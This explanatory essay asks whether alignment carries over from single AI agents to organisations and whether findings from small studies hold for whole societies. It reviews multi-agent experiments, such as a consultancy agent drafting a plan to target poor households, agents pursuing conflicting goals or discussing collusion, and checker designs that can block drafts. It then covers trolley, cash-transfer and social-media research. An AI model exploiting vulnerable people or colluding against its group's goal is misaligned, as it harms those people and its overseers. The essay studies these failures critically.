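In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and organisations, although organisations still produced some very poor proposals in two of the consultancy scenarios. Organisations also lost most of their advantage in business value. In the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Better training of the individual model therefore narrowed the gap in some tasks but not others, and nobody could have predicted which from the single agent's scores.

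Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models had little or no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence both alone and in organisations. GPT-5-mini's organisations often failed to send emails in the right format, and did worse on business value than single agents. Because Anthropic's constitution may be an unfair standard for OpenAI's models, the researchers also graded them by OpenAI's own published standard. They found differences in only some scenarios, including one of 1.4 points on the bank's request. They do not know whether OpenAI trained these models on that standard.

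The researchers chose tasks in which profit conflicts with good conduct, so the results do not show how often organisations behave worse in ordinary work. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Did every agent follow the rule?

These results are weaker evidence about composition than they first seem, because at least one agent, the communication director that wrote the plan to target poor households, did not follow Claude's constitution. In the earlier notation, joining an organisation moved some of the agents' acts outside *R*, the set of acts that the rule permits, which is a failure of compliance even if the organisation caused it.

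Other agents may have done nothing wrong. Looking up average incomes by postcode is harmless in most projects, and the agent that did it might not have known what the figures were for. Researchers could grade each agent's contribution as well as the final proposal to separate the two kinds of failure. If every contribution passed and the proposal failed, they would have found a failure of composition.

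An organisation of AI agents can fail because agents break a standard that nobody passed on to them, or because the result is bad even though they all keep to the standard. Tests of a single agent would miss both problems, so a company deciding whether to use such an organisation needs to test it as a whole. A manager can address the first problem by including the standard in every subtask. For the second, the company needs a rule about the result.

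### From agents to groups to society

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann argues more broadly that alignment does not carry over from agents to groups, or from groups to the society around them, so people have to establish it again at each level.

To extend his argument from single agents to groups, he relies on the results of Shen and colleagues and on the experiments described earlier about conformity and the order in which agents act. He also cites a 2026 study by Nakamura and colleagues, who gave agents a shared goal and let them talk privately. Some agents began to pursue conflicting goals and the group did worse, although agents who discussed colluding did not always collude.

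For the step from groups to society, he offers examples of a different kind. In one, a small gang of hackers cannot break into a system because they don't know the software it runs on. An AI model explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack possible. This resembles the case of Ana's employer, where three permitted facts revealed a diagnosis. It is a problem for any rule that judges one answer at a time.

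Another of his examples is predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. Suppose two districts each have ten crimes a day, police record only the crimes that happen where they patrol, and a program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. If one district starts with one extra crime on record, it gets all the patrols, and after 30 days its recorded total is 301 higher than the other's. Every entry is accurate, but the totals make crime look more common in that district, even though both districts have the same crime rate.

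That program was aligned if its aim was to send patrols where recorded crime was highest, but not if its aim was to send them where actual crime was highest. In the second case, the fault lies in the program, not in how society responded to it. Großmann warns against calling a system misaligned just because the outcome was bad, and says that people should specify the target in advance. This should also apply to his own examples of harm from aligned systems.

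His claim that alignment "does not generally compose" could mean that aligned agents do not always form aligned groups, or that they usually do not. One counterexample is enough to establish the first reading, and Franco and Gershenson's pairs of programs provide one, though it is contrived. Establishing the second would require a fair sample of the organisations that people actually use. No study he cites has such a sample, and the results for Opus 4.5 show that adherence can carry over almost completely from single agents to groups.

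A certificate for one model does not cover a group of them, so developers have to test the group and watch what it does after release. Aligning individual models may still be worthwhile. Großmann calls the pursuit of alignment "misguided" in his abstract, but in his conclusion he says, more reasonably, that much of this research is valuable and that institutions must also become more resilient. He considers the objection that AI is a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to control. He replies that institutions also change in response to AI, which can create new risks.

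### When more aligned agents seemed to make things worse

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that adding aligned agents to a group can do harm. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. He simulated ten people in a residential home where an authority figure introduces sexual coercion, punishes those who resist and finally demands silence. He instructed some agents to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

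Fukui scored each group on an index of "collective pathology". The index rises when agents use more sexual words or write more private thoughts, which they mark with brackets or asterisks. It falls when they use more protective words.

In English, raising the number of instructed agents from zero to ten lowered the index from 1.27 to −1.22, and the first two agents accounted for over a third of the fall. In Japanese, the index rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui calls this "alignment backfire". He notes that about 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were general appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or suggested a procedure. General appeals may do little for the person under attack, but they cannot explain why the index rose, because protective words lower it whatever form they take.

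He then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. In eight languages, the index was higher when every agent had the instruction than when none did, and in the other eight it was lower. He grouped the languages by this result. In the group where the index was higher, the overall effect was close to zero and could have been due to chance.

The index is also a doubtful measure of bad behaviour. Only the private thoughts differed reliably between the two groups of languages, and an agent that wrote "this is wrong" in brackets would raise its group's score. When the authority figure tried to force intimacy, fully instructed groups did better in Japanese, refusing 74% of the time compared with 37% in English.

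Another reason for caution is that the results above all come from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. When Fukui tried two others, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, neither showed the reversal in Japanese, though he ran only ten simulations for each condition. The instruction was always in English, and no native speakers checked the translations of the other materials. The abstract describes all four of his studies as preregistered, meaning that he recorded his plans in advance, but according to the text, the first study, in which he found the reversal, was not. The findings are a good reason to test groups of agents in more than one language, but not good evidence that aligned agents make groups worse.

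### Giving a checker the power to block

If organisations can make good agents behave badly, a different design might get good results from unreliable ones. In the example of eight agents who each refuse a bad request 60% of the time, suppose any one of them could stop the proposal. It would then go ahead only if all eight were willing, which would happen less than 0.1% of the time. But mistaken refusals would add up too. If each agent wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, the organisation would block about a third of them.

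Waites (2026) argues for designs of this general kind in *Artificial Organisations*. Human institutions do not depend on everyone being trustworthy. For example, auditors check accounts that others have prepared, and reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Waites built a document-writing system on the same principle. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from a set of sources. A second, the Corroborator, checks the draft against those sources and sends it back if it finds unsupported claims. A third, the Critic, then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, so that it judges only the text itself. The software gives the Critic no way to open the sources, whatever instructions it receives.

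In one task, the system had to summarise the themes of a body of research, but its only source was a list of search results. The Composer first invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later draft only listed what the source contained, and the Critic gave it 28. In the next draft, the Composer refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, although nobody had told the agents to refuse. That draft scored 85, the usual pass mark.

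The system completed 69% of 474 tasks. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of about 25 points from the first draft to the last.

These figures do not show that the structure made the system reliable. A project normally continues until the Critic gives it at least 85, so the last score would usually be higher than the first even if the scores varied at random. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but tossing a coin would produce the same split. No outside experts measured how often the Corroborator was right. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so the checker may share the writer's blind spots. People supervised the work throughout, and the system itself drafted the paper under Waites's direction.

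Waites admits that he has no controlled comparison and presents his results as a reason to run one. The obvious tests are to give the same tasks to a single agent and to a version of the system in which the Critic can see the sources.

Like Shen and colleagues, Waites studied organisations that restrict what each agent knows, but the restrictions had different effects. In the consultancy, the agents who needed to know the purpose of the plan often saw only their own part of it. Waites's Corroborator sees the whole draft and all the sources, has one clear question to answer and can stop the draft. The power to stop work is not enough on its own, since the reviewers in the software team could reject code but seldom checked it closely enough to do so. It is also easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether a lending plan exploits the poor.

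Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review did not close the gap. A stronger trial would give their consultancy a checker that reads the client's request, the complete proposal and the constitution, and can send the proposal back as often as necessary. Researchers would have to compare business value as well as adherence, because a checker that rejected everything would score perfectly on adherence.

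## Do ethical findings from small studies hold for a whole society?

Researchers can't test a whole society in advance the way a company can test a whole organisation of AI agents before relying on it. Instead, they study a few hundred or a few thousand people and then have to decide whether the result will hold for the whole society.

Some of these studies record what people judge to be right in a hypothetical case, while others measure how a rule or policy affects people's welfare. The judgements may not hold for a whole society because people choose differently when the harm is real or the decision affects their own family. The measured effects may also change with scale, since something that helps a few people can have a smaller or larger effect when everyone gets it.

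### Five mice or one

Moral psychologists often ask people to imagine a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless they divert it towards one other person. Researchers call diverting it the *consequentialist* choice, because it causes less harm overall, and refusing the *deontological* choice, because it fits the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas match what they do. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a laboratory with two cages connected to an electric shock machine. An experimenter told each student that five mice in one cage would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse actually received a shock. Another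 83 students only read about this situation and said what they would do.

Among the students who read about the mice, 34% chose not to press the button, compared with 16% of those in the laboratory. All the students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. Those who rated the consequentialist options higher were more likely to say they would press the button, but the ratings did not significantly predict whether students in the laboratory pressed it. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

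The laboratory result does not rule out a link between the ratings and behaviour. A given rise in the ratings multiplied the odds of pressing the button by an estimated 2.14 in the described case and 1.35 in the laboratory. But the published figures imply a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory estimate, which includes 2.14, so the link could be equally strong in both.

In *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), a later experiment that Roets also worked on, 438 participants faced a real choice between letting several people suffer a minor physical harm and actively harming one. Another version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. When they faced the choice again, about a third switched, mainly to share the harm more equally. A survey in which people answer each question only once would not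 detect this concern for fairness over time.

Other research shows that people's moral choices and judgments depend on the details of a case. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) examined an earlier finding that people judge a trolley case differently depending on the role of the person who acts. The difference reversed when the problem had a more familiar setting.

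Researchers can also misread why people chose as they did. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) criticises inferring someone's moral reasoning from a single choice. The inference assumes that all moral reasoning is either consequentialist or deontological, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group divert the trolley, the whole group may have chosen at random. In the mouse experiment, a student who was still undecided after 20 seconds would have counted as deontological.

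The mouse experiment is good evidence that a survey can mispredict how often people will make a choice. But the choice was about mice, and on average the students were 55% sure that no shocks would follow. The experiment also cannot show which choice is right, since a majority can be mistaken in a laboratory as well as in a survey.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

The effects of a moral rule on a society also depend on how people respond to it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. Respondents approved of such cars for other people but were less keen to buy one themselves, especially when they imagined family members inside. They also disapproved of regulations requiring this behavior and said they would be less likely to buy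 a self-driving car under them.

Thoma's car owners would each choose a selfish setting but prefer every car to have an altruistic one. If the respondents were all like them, they should have welcomed a law requiring altruistic settings, because it would give them what they prefer. They did not, so at least some of them must have had another objection, perhaps to the government deciding whether their children die.

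Their reluctance could make the rule lead to more deaths. In an invented example, ordinary cars cause 100 deaths a year per million cars, while self-driving cars cause 10 if they protect their passengers and 9 if they minimise deaths.

| Required setting | Share of cars that are self-driving | Deaths per million self-driving cars | Deaths per million cars of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 60% | 10 | 46 |
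| Minimise deaths | 30% | 9 | 73 |

The setting that saves more lives per car leads to more deaths overall because it puts buyers off. A government that asked people only which setting was more moral would not learn this. However, Bonnefon and colleagues recorded only what people said they would buy, and the mouse experiment is a reason to be careful with such answers. People might object to the law now and still buy the cars once their neighbours had them.

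### When one person's treatment affects another

Studies of effects avoid some of these problems because they record what happens to people. In a typical trial, researchers choose at random who receives a treatment, such as job coaching, and compare those people with the rest. This works well if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. When it does, statisticians call this *interference*, or a spillover.

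Let *Y*(1, *s*) be the average outcome for people who receive a measure when a share *s* of the population receives it, and *Y*(0, *s*) the average outcome for people who do not. A small trial estimates

*Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*), with *s* close to 0.

A government that must choose between giving the measure to everyone and giving it to no one needs to know

*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0).

The two quantities are equal if there is no interference, because *s* then does not affect anyone's outcome. Interference can make them differ in size or even in sign, and adding more people to the same small trial would only make the estimate of the wrong one more precise.

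Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 40 jobs. Coaching makes a person twice as likely to get a job as someone without coaching, but it creates no new jobs.

| Share coached | Coached people who find work | Others who find work | All who find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 64% | 32% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% | 27% | 40% |
| 75% | 46% | 23% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | – | 40% |

In a trial that coached a quarter of the town, 64% of the coached people would get jobs, compared with 32% of the others. Despite this apparent success, nobody would be better off than before if the government then coached everybody, because the coached people in the trial took every extra job from someone else.

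### Varying the share treated

Researchers can detect whether a measure harms people who don't receive it by comparing whole areas. They randomly choose what share of people in each area will receive the measure, with none in some areas, and then randomly choose who those people are. If untreated people do worse in areas where many others are treated than in areas where nobody is, the measure has harmed them.

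Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study help with finding work for young, educated job seekers in France. They assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be offered the help, which was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, unemployed people in the programme were significantly more likely than the others to have found a stable job.

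The programme's gains would have been the main result of an ordinary trial, but Crépon and colleagues found that they did not last and came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers outside the programme. These losses were greatest where jobs were scarce and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

A programme of this kind also raises a moral question that an ordinary trial would not reveal. An adviser who helps her own client is following a sensible small-scale rule, but some of that help may be moving the client ahead of another jobseeker. This might be justified if the client had been out of work for longer, but not merely because the client had an adviser.

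Interference can also make a measure more valuable. *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment across 653 villages in rural Kenya, in which more than 10,500 poor households received about $1,000 each. The money came to over 15% of local GDP. Recipients bought and owned more. Households that received nothing also gained, as did local firms, and prices hardly rose.

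The researchers estimated a *multiplier* of 2.5, meaning that each dollar they gave away raised local economic activity by $2.50. In a simple textbook model, this would happen if people spent 60 cents of every extra dollar locally. The shopkeepers who received the 60 cents would spend 36 cents of it locally, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5.

An ordinary trial would have underestimated these benefits. If recipients gained $300 each and their neighbours gained $200, a comparison between them would show a benefit of only $100 for recipients and none for anyone else.

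The French job seekers competed for a limited number of jobs, while the Kenyan households bought things from their neighbours. A similar difference could decide whether a moral rule that works in one place also works across a society. In the earlier example, patients speak more openly to their doctors at a hospital that adopts strict confidentiality. If this happens because cautious patients move there from other hospitals, the benefit will disappear once every hospital has the rule, but if it happens because patients come to trust doctors in general, the benefit may grow.

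Trials of whole areas assume that the effects stay inside each area. Suppose two towns each have 40 people in work. Everyone in the first town receives job coaching, nobody in the second does, and ten jobs pass from people in the second town to people in the first. The first town then has 50 people in work and the second has 30. A researcher who compares them will report a gain of 20 jobs, but the true gain is zero. Using larger areas that are farther apart reduces this problem, but a country contains fewer of them, so the comparison becomes less precise.

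### Why effects shrink

In *What can we learn from experiments?*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind note that effects found in small studies often become much smaller when governments apply the same measures widely. They group the causes under three headings: statistical inference, the people in the study, and the study's setting.

Selective publication can make a measure's benefit seem to shrink when a whole society adopts it, even if the measure works as well as before. Suppose a measure has a true benefit of 2 units, and small studies of it have a standard error of 2. If journals publish only estimates above 4, the average published estimate will be about 5. A government that relies on those studies will expect a benefit of about 5 but get 2.

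The people in a study may also differ from the rest of society. Parents who volunteer for a reading programme may be keener than most to read to their children, so the programme may do less for families who did not volunteer. Researchers could reduce this problem without making the study larger by choosing families at random and working hard to include the reluctant ones.

Changes in the situation are harder to study on a small scale. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) describes an experiment that List and colleagues ran with the ride-hailing company Uber in Seattle. Customers who received a $5 discount took more rides than those who did not, and the extra earnings covered the cost of the discount. When Uber extended the offer to a larger group, there were not enough drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall.

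A confidentiality rule might do well in one hospital and badly in a hundred for several reasons, which call for different responses. The first result may have been luck, or that hospital's doctors may have been unusually discreet. Neither would show that the rule fails because the system is large. To show that, researchers would have to find that the rule works less well in the same kind of hospital when more of the surrounding hospitals adopt it.

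### Leaving alone and leaving together

Even accurate measurements of individuals' choices can lead to wrong conclusions about a whole society. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility in experiments about TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. It calls a product a *trap* for someone who chooses to use it but would prefer that it did not exist.

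The researchers asked students who used a platform how much money they would want to give it up for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers might make one of them an offer based on those answers. The researchers then asked about a larger study in which other students at the same university would also leave the platform.

| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
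|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to leave if the researchers offered other participants money to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

Economists usually value a free product by how much people would have to be paid to give it up on their own. By that measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user. But the same users would have paid an average of $24 for all of them to give it up together.

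The answers are consistent because not using TikTok is much worse when everyone else uses it. If *v* is the value of being the only person without it, compared with a world where nobody has it, then

payment to leave alone = value of using it with everyone else − *v*.

For TikTok, the value of using it with everyone else is −$24, so *v* is −$24 − $55 = −$79. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53.

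| Situation of an average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

If the average user is the only one to leave TikTok, she goes from −$24 to −$79, a loss of $55. If everybody leaves, she goes from −$24 to zero, a gain of $24. A researcher who studied only individual departures would conclude that closing TikTok would harm its users, but these figures suggest it would benefit them on average.

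This poses a difficulty for the small-scale rule that adults may use whatever they like if nobody deceives or forces them. Every user in the table follows the rule and makes the best choice open to her. But their use leaves people who stay away worse off, and that discomfort pushes some of them to join. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would have paid something for the others to leave.

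Users also disagreed with one another, which the average does not show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, but many others wanted the platforms to stay. Someone who cares mostly about individual freedom could accept every figure in the study and still oppose closing the platforms.

### How far can the social media result be trusted?

The result is more credible because the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people can enjoy regardless of who else uses them, and users placed a positive value on those apps existing. This suggests that the method does not make every product look like a trap. Among users who wished a platform would go away, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

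The researchers also asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for everyone to leave for a month. For Instagram, 57% said yes, more than the 46% who would have paid. People may want a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear, so a four-week valuation is uncertain evidence about a permanent ban.

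The sample was also self-selected, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the main results probably overstate how unhappy students in general are with it. The results for people who did not use Instagram are even less reliable, because the sample included only 25 of them.

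In the question about everyone leaving, students also knew that the researchers would pay the others whatever they required. A generous student might have chosen for everyone to leave partly so that her friends would get the money. But the same payments applied to the map apps, whose value stayed positive, so generosity is unlikely to explain the whole result. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

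Answers to the study's middle question suggest that voluntary agreements to leave may not hold. Even if the researchers also offered others money to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to do so. A student might therefore vote for everyone to leave but quietly stay on. A campus that wanted everyone off TikTok would need a way to check that students kept their promise.

Results for a campus may not hold for a country. Students estimated that about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students, so a campus-wide break would leave many of their connections in place. In a whole country, people might also move to other platforms together. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025, revised 2026) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with a single user leaving, and found that people valued other social apps substantially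 more under the ban. If those apps are traps too, closing one platform could strengthen the others.

Bursztyn and colleagues prefer restricting features that make life worse for non-users, rather than a general ban for adults. TikTok, for example, hides comments from anyone without an account. Restricting such features is a sensible first step because it reduces harm to non-users without taking anything from people who enjoy the platform. But their experiment did not test such restrictions, and users might still fear missing out on the videos themselves.

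### What a trial in many areas cannot reach

A trial can vary a policy across hundreds of towns and still miss its effects on the whole country. If the French programme had slightly lowered wages everywhere, because employers had more applicants to choose from, wages would have fallen by the same amount in towns with and without the programme. Comparing those towns would not have revealed the fall.

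The money for the Kenyan transfers came from outside the villages, but a government that gave cash to every household would have to raise taxes, borrow or print money. Taxpayers might then spend less in other villages, and a larger rise in spending might push up prices. The multiplier of 2.5 is therefore good evidence about the effects of sending money to a poor region, but much weaker evidence about the effects of sending it to everyone at once.

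Norms may also take longer to change than any trial lasts. A student who gives up Instagram for four weeks knows her friends will soon be back on it, so she has little reason to find new ways of meeting them. If Instagram had closed for good, people might have started more clubs, or they might have become lonelier. A patient who knows a confidentiality rule will expire next year may keep her secrets, because someone could read the records later. A longer trial would help, but it would delay a rule that might be protecting people, and people would still know it was a trial.

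Once a whole country adopts a rule, nobody can observe the same country without it. Researchers can compare it with other countries, but there are few of them and they differ from one another. Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts. Suppose a researcher compared it with 20 similar countries and found that teenagers' mental health had improved most in Australia. If the ban did nothing and each country was equally likely to come first, Australia would still have about a 5% chance of coming first.

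In reality, countries do not adopt such laws at random. A government may act because teenagers are doing unusually badly, and their health might have improved without the law. It may also pay for more counsellors in the same year. Countries affect one another too. If platforms responded to the Australian law by changing their products everywhere, teenagers in the other 20 countries might benefit as well, and the comparison would make a successful law look ineffective.
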